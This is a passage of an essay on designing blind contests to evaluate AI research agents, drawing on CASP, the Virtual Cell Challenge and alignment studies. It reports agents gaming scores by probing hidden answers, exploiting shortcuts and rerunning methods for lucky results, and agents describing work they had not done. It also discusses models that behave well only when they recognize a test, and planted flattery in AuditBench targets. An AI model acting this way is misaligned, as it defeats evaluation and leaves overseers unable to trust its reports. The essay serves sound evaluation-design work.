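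The agents could not see the correct answers, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and get a score each time, which undid much of the blinding. If a test has 1,000 questions, changing one answer moves the accuracy up or down by 0.1 percentage points, so each submission can reveal a correct answer. Agents did this for the questions they were least sure of. They also trained with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result. CASP, by contrast, accepts at most five models of a target and gives no score until the contest is over. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, such as about ten over hundreds of hours.

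Other agents found shortcuts in the data. On mathematics problems, one agent ignored the teacher after noticing that the most common answer was usually right. On programming problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. The researchers had not predicted any of these shortcuts. They disqualified the entries, but the shortcuts make results on new data much more important than the score of 0.97.

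Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports those results for two of the best methods. The researchers could adjust settings for the new data but could not change the methods.

| Method found on chat data | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Best method | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method | 0.75 | Worse than the weak teacher alone |

The best method's score on programming was still about double the human baseline. When the team tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training systems, the improvement was half a point, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of getting preferences out of the larger model was too simple. The agents' findings were useful for two small models and similar data, but there is no evidence yet that they help with the models that companies release.

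### Repairing known failures

A follow-up study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), gave agents ten problems that already have benchmarks, including deception, flattery of users' opinions and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 trained small models to do better on three to five benchmarks for each problem. The agents never saw the test questions, and a separate benchmark for each problem was hidden from them entirely.

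The scoring discourages lopsided improvements. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated what share of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the new training closed. They then took the geometric mean of these shares, which is the nth root of the product of n shares. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 60%, but the geometric mean is zero.

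According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. The top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten problems. The methods the researchers selected for further tests worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and mostly reduced bad behavior in conversations run by Petri. This evidence is stronger than the earlier study's because the researchers planned several tests on new material from the start.

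The human comparison is less convincing. Twenty-eight safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and the best agent methods beat theirs on all seven problems the researchers tried. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a direct comparison. They also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent reran an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

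The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 5 choose training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model. Here, the agent was optimizing Petri scores, and the final comparison also used Petri. The result therefore shows that an agent can improve a stronger model's audit scores, but it is weaker evidence that the model became equally safe in ways the audit did not cover.

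### Models that recognize a test

A model may behave well because it has detected that someone is testing it. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) notes that invented test scenarios can contain contradictions and other cues that reveal they are tests. Bowkis and colleagues describe how an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal an experiment's purpose to the model under test.

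Suppose a model recognizes a share r of its tests and always behaves well in those. In the others, it misbehaves at a rate d, as it would in real use. Then

observed rate of misbehavior = (1 − r)d

If d is 10% and the model recognizes 95% of its tests, it misbehaves in only 0.5% of them. A training method that raised r to 99% and left d unchanged would lower the observed rate to 0.1%. This would look like a fivefold improvement, although the model would be just as dangerous in use. In their work on larger models, Chen and colleagues guarded against this by rejecting methods that made the model more likely to recognize a test.

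Such a model resembles a fold-switching protein, because an assessor who tests it under only one condition can score it accurately and still miss its other state. As with the protein, the assessor has to create both conditions and report the results separately.

One of the behaviors planted in AuditBench's target models is to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treat everyone else normally. The investigator rarely found this by chatting with the target. When a tool made the target write the user's side of the conversation, the target invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This prompted the investigator to compare different kinds of user, and it then found the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on models with the weaker training against confessing.

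The analogy between RfaH and a model that recognizes tests fails because only the model responds to being tested. RfaH changes shape when it meets a particular enzyme and DNA sequence, and a laboratory can supply both. The model behaves well when it detects a test, so an attempt to observe how it behaves otherwise can itself bring back the good behavior. Developers who repeatedly correct the faults their tests reveal may make this worse by teaching the model to recognize tests better, whereas a protein does not change its sequence in response to CASP's scoring rules.

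AI models are easier to study than proteins in one respect, because researchers can run exact copies of a model under thousands of conditions and examine its internal activity. Continuation audits make use of this. An automated auditor takes a real, harmless coding session and continues it for several turns, so the test begins with a real history instead of an invented one. This should make the test harder for the model to recognize, but the auditor still writes the later turns, and they could reveal that it is a test.

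### Which alignment claims a contest could score

| Status | Examples of claims | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scorable now | One training method resists more jailbreaks than another; a method for weak supervision works on new data | A new measurement that entrants can't see |
| Scorable with planted answers | A tool can find a hidden objective; an audit can catch a model that behaves well only for certain users | The flaw that the organizers planted |
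| Not scorable at present | A much more capable future model will have no hidden goals; a model is safe enough to release | None that arrives in time |

Which row a claim belongs in depends on how it is worded. A contest can now score "this method reduces deception on five unseen benchmarks" but not "this method makes models honest." Claims in the middle row are reliable only to the extent that planted flaws resemble natural ones.

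Some of the unscorable claims rest mainly on argument. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) notes that much of the work of preparing for AI risks lacks practical feedback from experiments and calls for the kind of reasoning used in philosophy. Other unscorable claims require combining many results, each of which might be scorable alone. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all suggest a new model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal) but all depend on the same assumption. Suppose the risk of scheming was 50% beforehand, and that after all ten papers there is still a 10% chance that the assumption is false and the papers are uninformative. The risk is then at least 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%, however many more papers rely on the same assumption. A contest could score every paper as correct and still not reveal the remaining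 risk.

Some claims about future models could be scored once those models exist. Chen and colleagues suggest training a system to predict new failures in one generation of models from what was known about earlier ones. Contest organizers could ask entrants for such predictions before a model's release and score them against later audits. This would work only for failures that an audit can detect, and success at forecasting one generation's failures might not carry over to a model that is much more capable or built differently.

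## What the cases share and how to design a contest for research agents

The table compares CASP14, the round that AlphaFold 2 won in 2020, with eight of the newer tests of AI systems.

| Test | Who has the answer | How it stays hidden | Targets | Measure and judge | What the score can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASP14 | Laboratories that measured the structures | Not public before the deadline | 92 domains | Distance from the measured structure; independent assessors | A protein's second fold |
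| First Proof, October 2026 | Mathematicians who proved the results | Unpublished | 10 problems | Ratings by 30 referees | Skill at choosing questions and concepts |
| Science Prediction Universe, private tasks | Partner laboratories | Unpublished | 16 rankings from four series of experiments | Rank correlation, calculated by a program | The size of the differences |
| Claude's synthesis plans | Three professors | Unpublished; no internet access | 4 molecules | The professors' opinions | Whether the reactions work |
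| Forecasts of research ideas, unpublished set | Researchers who tried both ideas | Unpublished | 33 pairs | Match with the experimental result | Ideas other than new prompts |
| Shadow evaluations | Authors of unpublished papers | Unpublished | 2 questions | A conference review by those authors | Good answers the authors had not considered |
| Epoch AI's hidden method | Anyone, since January 2026 | Older models; no internet access | 1 method | Share of the human gain, after checks by staff | How a typical researcher would do |
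| *Into the Unknown* | Nobody | No answer exists | 15 problems | Scientists' conditions; graded by GPT-6 Astra | Unexpected discoveries |
| AuditBench | Organizers who planted the flaws | Investigator does not know the flaw | 56 models | A match among ten guesses | False alarms; natural flaws |

Most of these tests are small because an unpublished answer takes weeks or months of work to produce. AuditBench is larger because its organizers could make the answers themselves. Anyone designing a contest for research agents has to choose between a few real results and many artificial ones.

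In CASP, different people supply the answers, predict them and score the predictions. The newer tests often give two of these jobs to the same party. The same authors supplied the questions for the shadow evaluations and judged the agents' papers. Anthropic organized the synthesis test of its own models, and GPT-6 Astra graded its own work in *Into the Unknown*. Combining jobs saves time, and the person who knows the answer is often the best qualified to judge an agent's work. But outsiders have to rule out bias case by case, whereas CASP's rules prevent much of it.

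The gaps in the last column come from the choice of targets and the scoring rule, not from leaks, so stricter secrecy would not have closed them. A bad scoring rule can also reward the wrong predictions.

### Hidden data with an exploitable score

The Arc Institute, a biology research institute in California, held the first Virtual Cell Challenge in 2025, inspired by CASP. Arc's researchers turned down 300 genes, one at a time, in human embryonic stem cells and measured how the activity of about 18,000 genes changed each time. Entrants could train on the results for 150 of the 300 genes and received live scores on another 50, according to BiopharmaTrend's *Arc Institute launches Virtual Cell Challenge* (2025). Scores on the remaining 100 decided the ranking.

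The organizers combined three measures. The mean absolute error is the average gap between predicted and measured gene activity. The differential expression score is based on how many of the genes that really changed were also among the predicted changes. The perturbation discrimination score tests whether the prediction for one silenced gene is closer to the measurement for that gene than to the measurements for the others. If k of the other N − 1 measurements are closer to the prediction, the score is

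1 − k/(N − 1)

A perfect method scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5.

Arc scored every measure relative to a baseline that predicted the same average response for every gene. If E is an entry's mean absolute error and B is the baseline's, the error score was in effect

max(0, 1 − E/B)

An entry slightly worse than the baseline therefore got the same zero as one that was wildly wrong. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* says that almost all models did worse than the baseline on this measure. Entrants then had no reason to keep their errors small, and the discrimination score gave them a reason to exaggerate. Suppose silencing one gene raises the activity of gene G by 1 unit, and silencing another raises it by 0.1. A prediction of 1 for the first is perfect, and it is 0.9 closer to the right measurement than to the wrong one. A prediction of 10 is also 0.9 closer, because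 it is 9 units from the right measurement and 9.9 from the wrong one, so the discrimination score treats the two predictions alike.

This example comes from *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge* by LaPierre, who entered the contest. He reports that the winner's error was more than 37 times the baseline's, and that every other team in the top ten did worse. Without the floor at zero, an error 37 times the baseline's would score 1 − 37 = −36. Even with perfect scores on the other two measures, the average would be about −11.

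Entrants discovered the weakness while the contest was running, and one leading entry was named "Leaderboard Hacker". *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025) describes how simple changes to the numbers, such as increasing their variance, could multiply a score. Random data changed in this way sometimes outscored the best models.

Arc blocked one version of the trick, but Chu describes another in *Virtual Cell Challenge Shenanigans*. Entrants also submitted the untreated cells that the scoring program used for comparison, and she set the gene activity in these to almost zero. Highly active genes then seemed to change the most, and they are often the genes that really do change. Chu used the same prediction for every silenced gene, so it contained no information about any particular gene's effect, but its differential expression score on the training data was still 0.32.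 LaPierre got only about 0.39 when he split the real cells in half and scored one half against the other.

Chu's team had earlier found a clue in the task description. Arc had hidden the measurements themselves, but it told entrants how many cells it had measured for each silenced gene and how much RNA it had typically detected per cell. These numbers tend to vary with how strongly the silencing affects the cells, so the team could use them to estimate how many genes would change.

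The entries did contain some real information. In *Effects of Distance Metrics and Scaling on the Perturbation Discrimination Score*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), whose team came third, used measurements from a different cell line as predictions for the stem cells. These predictions scored barely above 0.5 on Arc's version of the discrimination score, but almost 0.8 on a version that compares only the direction of the changes. Exaggerating a prediction makes Arc's version behave more like the directional one, so some of the higher scores reflected a signal that Arc's version had obscured. Liu and colleagues suggest scoring only the direction, or rescaling each prediction to the size of the true response before measuring distances. Arc Institute also maintains that teams could not reach the top without capturing some real biology. Even so, the leading entries fell short of the organizers'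 stated aim, which was to replace the experiment.

Arc thought it unfair to change the scoring drastically during the contest, so it added a $100,000 prize for the best average rank on seven measures. Only the 50 final entries with the highest scores on the original measures were eligible, so a team that had kept its errors small at the expense of its original score could still be ineligible.

Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that the organizers used six measures that year, provided no training set and kept three cell lines for the final test. The answers were hidden, but DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that existing data from two other cell lines covered 298 of the 300 silenced genes, and that the leading teams adapted earlier results of this kind. The models learned much more about what cells have in common than about how they differ.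 The responses of different cell types to the same silenced gene had a similarity of 0.55 in real cells, compared with 0.77 to 0.89 in the ten leading models' predictions on the validation data.

The new scoring also didn't eliminate exaggerated predictions. Silencing a gene typically changed the activity of 22 to 44 other genes significantly, but the winning model, from the sequencing company Illumina, predicted about 500 such changes. Using more measures evidently makes a score harder to exploit, but doesn't guarantee that a high-scoring prediction is realistic.

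### The contest, step by step

If a company says that its agent can do machine-learning research without supervision, the organizers first have to turn this into a claim that results could contradict. One such claim is that the agent, given five training methods, $200 of computing and 24 hours, identifies the method that works best on unseen data at least 60% of the time, and more often than the company's previous agent. The agent may run its own experiments. Many claims about alignment cannot be made testable in this way, because no reference answer will arrive in time.

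The organizers publish the claim, the scoring program and the planned analysis before anyone enters. Andreoletti, Mangul and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, Reproducibility, and Progress*, recommend registering the protocol in advance where feasible and defining exactly which uses a test is meant to cover. In light of the Virtual Cell Challenge, it would also be sensible for organizers to try to game their own score, for example by entering random answers, the same answer for every target, and real predictions multiplied by ten. If any of these does well, they need to fix the score before the contest opens.

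**Recruiting targets.** The organizers ask research groups for targets, which are comparisons the groups have finished but not published. The groups deposit encrypted answers, don't present the results in talks, and avoid typing them into AI products that store prompts. Where possible, they repeat the key experiment to measure how noisy the result is. About one in six of the proteins that laboratories offered for CASP14 dropped out. At that rate, organizers who need 155 targets would need to recruit about 186.

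To look for accidental clues, the organizers can train a simple program on incidental details alone, such as the number of runs or the size of the files. If the program beats chance, they remove the details responsible. They should also avoid choosing targets based on how difficult they are for one entrant's model. If they want hard targets, they can screen candidates with several older models and report how many they rejected.

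**Adding rare targets and targets with several answers.** In some studies, the best method depends on the size of the model, two methods tie, or none of the five helps. Suppose such cases make up 5% of ordinary research. A random sample of 155 targets would include about eight, and an agent that failed on all eight might still have a true success rate of up to 32% on such cases, according to the 95% Wilson interval. If the organizers deliberately include 35 such cases and the agent fails on all of them, the upper limit falls to about 10%.

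The organizers then report the unusual targets separately. To estimate performance on everyday work, they weight the two groups by how common they are. An agent that succeeds on 63% of ordinary targets and no unusual ones would have an overall rate of 0.95 × 63% ≈ 60%. It would just meet the company's claim, and only the separate figure would show that it fails on unusual targets.

Entrants should be allowed to give several answers for any target, without being told which targets have more than one correct answer. The formula that CASP uses for contacts in complexes discourages long lists. If two of the five methods are equally good, an agent that names all five has a precision of 0.4 and a recall of 1, so it scores 2 × 0.4 × 1 / 1.4 ≈ 0.57. An agent that names only the right two scores 1. An agent that names just one of the two still scores 0.67, so the organizers should also report how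 often an agent found every correct answer.

**Committing to entries.** Each company names one main system before it sees the targets and states the model version, settings and budget. Otherwise it could enter ten versions and advertise the luckiest. The organizers run the systems themselves, as First Proof now does, so that nobody can give an agent hints or choose among its attempts. If a company will only run its system on its own computers, it must submit complete logs and disclose all human help, and the organizers list its result separately. Before the answers come out, the organizers publish a cryptographic hash of each entry, a short code that would not match if anyone later changed the file.

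Agents can also commit to their methods before running experiments. Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* says that ReplicatorBench, which tests whether agents can replicate studies in the social and behavioral sciences, requires them to register a plan before they run the analysis. In the contest, a registered plan would show whether an agent had decided in advance how to compare the five methods or had kept repeating experiments until its favorite won. The contest should let agents change their plans if they record why, because good researchers also abandon plans that don't work.

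**A system has to submit an answer or a logged refusal for each target.** If an agent gets 80 of 155 targets right and refuses 31, its success rate is 52% over all targets and 65% over those it attempted. If it had answered every refused target correctly, its rate over all targets would have been 72%. The organizers should report all three figures and also test a version that does not refuse, if the company provides one.

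**Adding baselines.** Random guessing would identify the best of five methods 20% of the time. A more demanding baseline picks the method that won in the most similar published study. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) describes how a regression model that statisticians first described in 1970 came 15th among the more than 300 teams that made final submissions to the 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge. The organizers should also run an older agent and give some human researchers the same budget and 24 hours.

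**Scoring.** Assessors with no entry and no financial tie to an entrant check the results under anonymous labels. In this contest, a program can do most of the scoring, but people still have to compare each agent's report with its logs, because agents in several of the tests described work they had not done. If the contest also includes open-ended papers, the assessors should also receive human-written papers in the same format. Two assessors should read each paper independently so that the organizers can report how often assessors disagree.

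**Publishing.** The organizers release all entries, including failed attempts, along with all logs, refusals and canceled targets, and explain why they canceled each target. Other researchers can then use the targets to find out why agents failed.

### How many targets the contest needs

Suppose the older agent succeeds on 50% of targets and the new one on 60%. The organizers want an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. If each agent has its own set of targets, the number needed per agent is

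n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p̄ is their average. With 0.5, 0.6 and 0.55, this gives about 387 targets per agent, or 774 altogether.

If both agents work on the same targets, those on which both succeed or both fail don't help to separate them. The calculation then depends on D, the share of targets on which exactly one agent succeeds, and d, the difference between the success rates:

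n = [1.96√D + 0.84√(D − d²)]² / d²

If the agents differ on a fifth of the targets, D is 0.2 and d is 0.1, so the organizers need about 155 targets. They would expect only the new agent to succeed on about 23 of them (15%), and only the older agent to succeed on about eight (5%).

The saving depends on how alike the agents are. If their successes were unrelated, exactly one of them would succeed on half the targets, and the organizers would need about 390 targets. Each agent would attempt as many targets as it would with separate sets, but the organizers would need only half as many in total. Two versions of one company's model will probably succeed on many of the same targets, while agents with different designs may not. A small pilot with two older agents would give a rough value for D.

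Smaller differences between agents take many more targets to detect. Telling a 50% success rate from 55% takes about 1,565 targets per agent if each agent gets a separate set, or 626 shared targets if the agents' results differ on a fifth of them. Telling 50% from 70% takes only about 93 per agent with separate sets. A contest with a few dozen targets can therefore detect an advance as large as AlphaFold 2's, but it cannot reliably rank agents of similar ability.

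With ten shared targets, as in First Proof, even large differences are uncertain. A two-sided sign test counts only the targets on which one agent succeeds and the other fails. The smallest significant result at the 5% level is six wins and no losses. If the agents were equally good, the chance that one of them would win all six is 2 × 0.5⁶, or about 3%, while for five targets it is about 6%. ProofCouncil's nine solutions and GPT-6 Astra's seven in October are too close to show which agent is better.

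These figures also assume that the targets are independent. If they come in groups of m, and the results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the organizers have to multiply the number of targets by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With five targets from each laboratory and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.2, so the number of targets needed rises from 155 to 341. The organizers should therefore ask many laboratories for one or two results each, even though getting a whole series from one laboratory is more convenient. Running an agent several times on each target reduces the effect of luck in individual runs but cannot make up for a narrow choice of targets.

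### Other ways to organize rounds

CAPRI, founded in 2001, is a blind contest for predicting how proteins fit together. It separates making models from choosing among them. *Prediction of homoprotein and heteroprotein complexes by protein docking and template‐based modeling* (Lensink, Velankar and colleagues, 2016) describes a typical round. Groups have about three weeks to submit ten models of a complex, and may upload 100 more. The organizers shuffle the uploaded models and remove the names. Other groups then have three days to choose the ten they think are best.

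This arrangement would suit research agents, which often generate reasonable ideas but judge them badly. One set of agents could propose experiments, and another could choose among the proposals without knowing who had made them. If the chosen experiments turned out badly, the organizers would have to run a sample of the rejected ones to find out whether the second set had judged badly or had no good proposals to choose from.

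In CAPRI's joint round with CASP in 2014, the organizers were unsure how many copies of a protein belong together for many of the 25 targets. A program had inferred the number from how the proteins packed in a crystal, and it was sometimes wrong. Predictions for these targets were much poorer, but they often gave useful clues to the right number. A contest for research agents could mark doubtful reference answers in advance and leave them out of the main score, then investigate if the predictions of several different systems contradict the same answer.

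Holding more frequent rounds does not create more targets. *Predictive and Experimental Approaches for Elucidating Protein–Protein Interactions and Quaternary Structures* describes CAPRI as having four rounds a year with only a few targets each. *Biomolecular Interaction Prediction in the Pre‐ and Post‐AlphaFold Era* (Lensink, Raouraoua and colleagues, 2025) reports that CAPRI's eighth evaluation had just 11 targets across rounds 47 to 55, excluding the rounds on COVID-19 and those shared with CASP.

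The SAMPL challenges, which test predictions about drug-like molecules, break a hard problem into simpler ones. Entrants may predict how a molecule divides between water and an oily liquid, or how strongly it binds to a small ring-shaped molecule, as well as how strongly a drug binds to a protein. Organizers can often have these simpler quantities measured for the contest, and a large error on one helps locate the fault in a method. Scoring research agents separately on designing an experiment, running it and interpreting the data would also help locate their faults.

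The Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre has organized blind tests of crystal structure prediction since 1999. Entrants receive a diagram of a molecule and predict how copies of it pack into a crystal. Many molecules can form more than one kind of crystal, so entrants submit ranked lists of structures. The seventh test, much like CAPRI, had separate phases for generating structures and ranking them. A list allows for several answers, but organizers still can't be sure that a predicted crystal is impossible just because nobody has made it. The same problem arises when an agent proposes an experiment that no group has tried.

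### Objections and replies

Cost is the most obvious objection. In *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem*, Behler, Ceriotti and colleagues (2026) favor blind challenges but acknowledge that they are hard to organize and take many resources, particularly if someone has to make new measurements. For AI agents, the cost depends mainly on the task. GPT-6 Astra cost $9.59 per ranking at medium effort, so 155 targets would cost about $1,500. If each target instead had the $3,000 model budget from the shadow evaluations, the total could be up to $465,000 per agent, not including graphics processors. Expert judges are harder to find than money. First Proof had 30 referees for ten problems, and at that rate 155 problems would need 465 referees.

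The organizers can reduce the cost by using shorter tasks with measured answers for the main comparison and asking experts to read only a random sample of longer projects. That sample would be too small to rank similar agents, but it could reveal a serious failing. A fund that all the companies pay into and the organizers control would be safer than a gift from one company. CASP's *Message Board* (2025) describes DeepMind's donation as unrestricted, so the organizers can decide how to spend it, but it does not pay for later rounds.

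Another objection is that contests are too slow. CASP takes place every two years, while Epoch AI's hidden training method stayed hidden from the newest models for about nine months after publication. A contest can instead run continuously. CAMEO, which tests protein structure prediction, runs a small blind test every week, using sequences that the Protein Data Bank publishes a few days before the structures. If research groups supplied three targets a week, a contest for agents would collect 155 in about a year, and a new agent could join at any time.

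If someone checks a continuous contest every week for a statistically significant lead, one will eventually appear by chance, so the organizers should fix the dates of official comparisons in advance. Agents that join in different months also face different targets, which makes their scores hard to compare directly. An older agent that attempts every target can serve as a common baseline. An open-weight model is the safest choice for this because no company can withdraw it.

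The organizers can also freeze the entries and wait for the answers. In 2025, the organizers of CASP and a related contest, RNA-Puzzles, piloted a competition in which teams submitted code for predicting RNA structures instead of the structures themselves. Such programs can run without help from their developers on targets that nobody had when the code was written. Andreoletti and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for confidential data, in which the organizers run the programs on a secure computer that the data never leave. This approach would suit open models better than those of companies that do not release their weights.

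Entrants may also tune their systems to the contest. Behler and colleagues warn that once funding and careers depend on a benchmark, developers favor designs that score well on it, sometimes at the expense of the problems that matter in practice. Fresh targets make tuning harder but do not prevent it, because entrants can still learn what kinds of question the organizers like and which answers score well. Live scores make tuning easier. In the 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge, the rankings of 638 teams on the practice data and the final test agreed fairly well overall, but differed considerably among the top 20. In a close field, chance would cause some of these differences, and so would tuning to the practice data.

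Tuning is harmless if the only way to raise the score is to get better at the real task. Organizers can get closer to this by giving no live scores on final targets and drawing each round from a different set of research groups. They can also keep one measure secret, publishing its hash before the contest so that they cannot change it afterwards. But entrants cannot object in advance to a measure they haven't seen, and critics of the Virtual Cell Challenge found its faults by examining the published rules. The secret measure should therefore only be a check on the main score and not decide the winner.

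Changing the organizers also helps, because entrants have less chance to learn one group's habits. Behler and colleagues suggest that the winner of each challenge organize the next one and not compete in it. This spreads the work and puts someone with recent experience in charge. It would work less well for AI agents, because only a few companies have the strongest models. Excluding the winner could remove the most important entrant, and a company in charge would see the unpublished results of research groups in its own field. Rotating the job among the universities and institutes that supply targets would avoid both problems, if they do not enter their own agents.

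The hardest objection to answer is that a contest covers only questions with a suitable reference answer. Identifying the best of five training methods is a small part of research, and an agent could do it well without ever thinking of a new one. The organizers can widen the range by adding forecasts of future experiments, planted faults in data or code, and a few shadow evaluations, with a separate score for each type. A shadow evaluation tests whether an agent can find its own approach to a question, but someone else still chooses the question. If an agent chose its own, it might take years to find out whether the question was worth asking.
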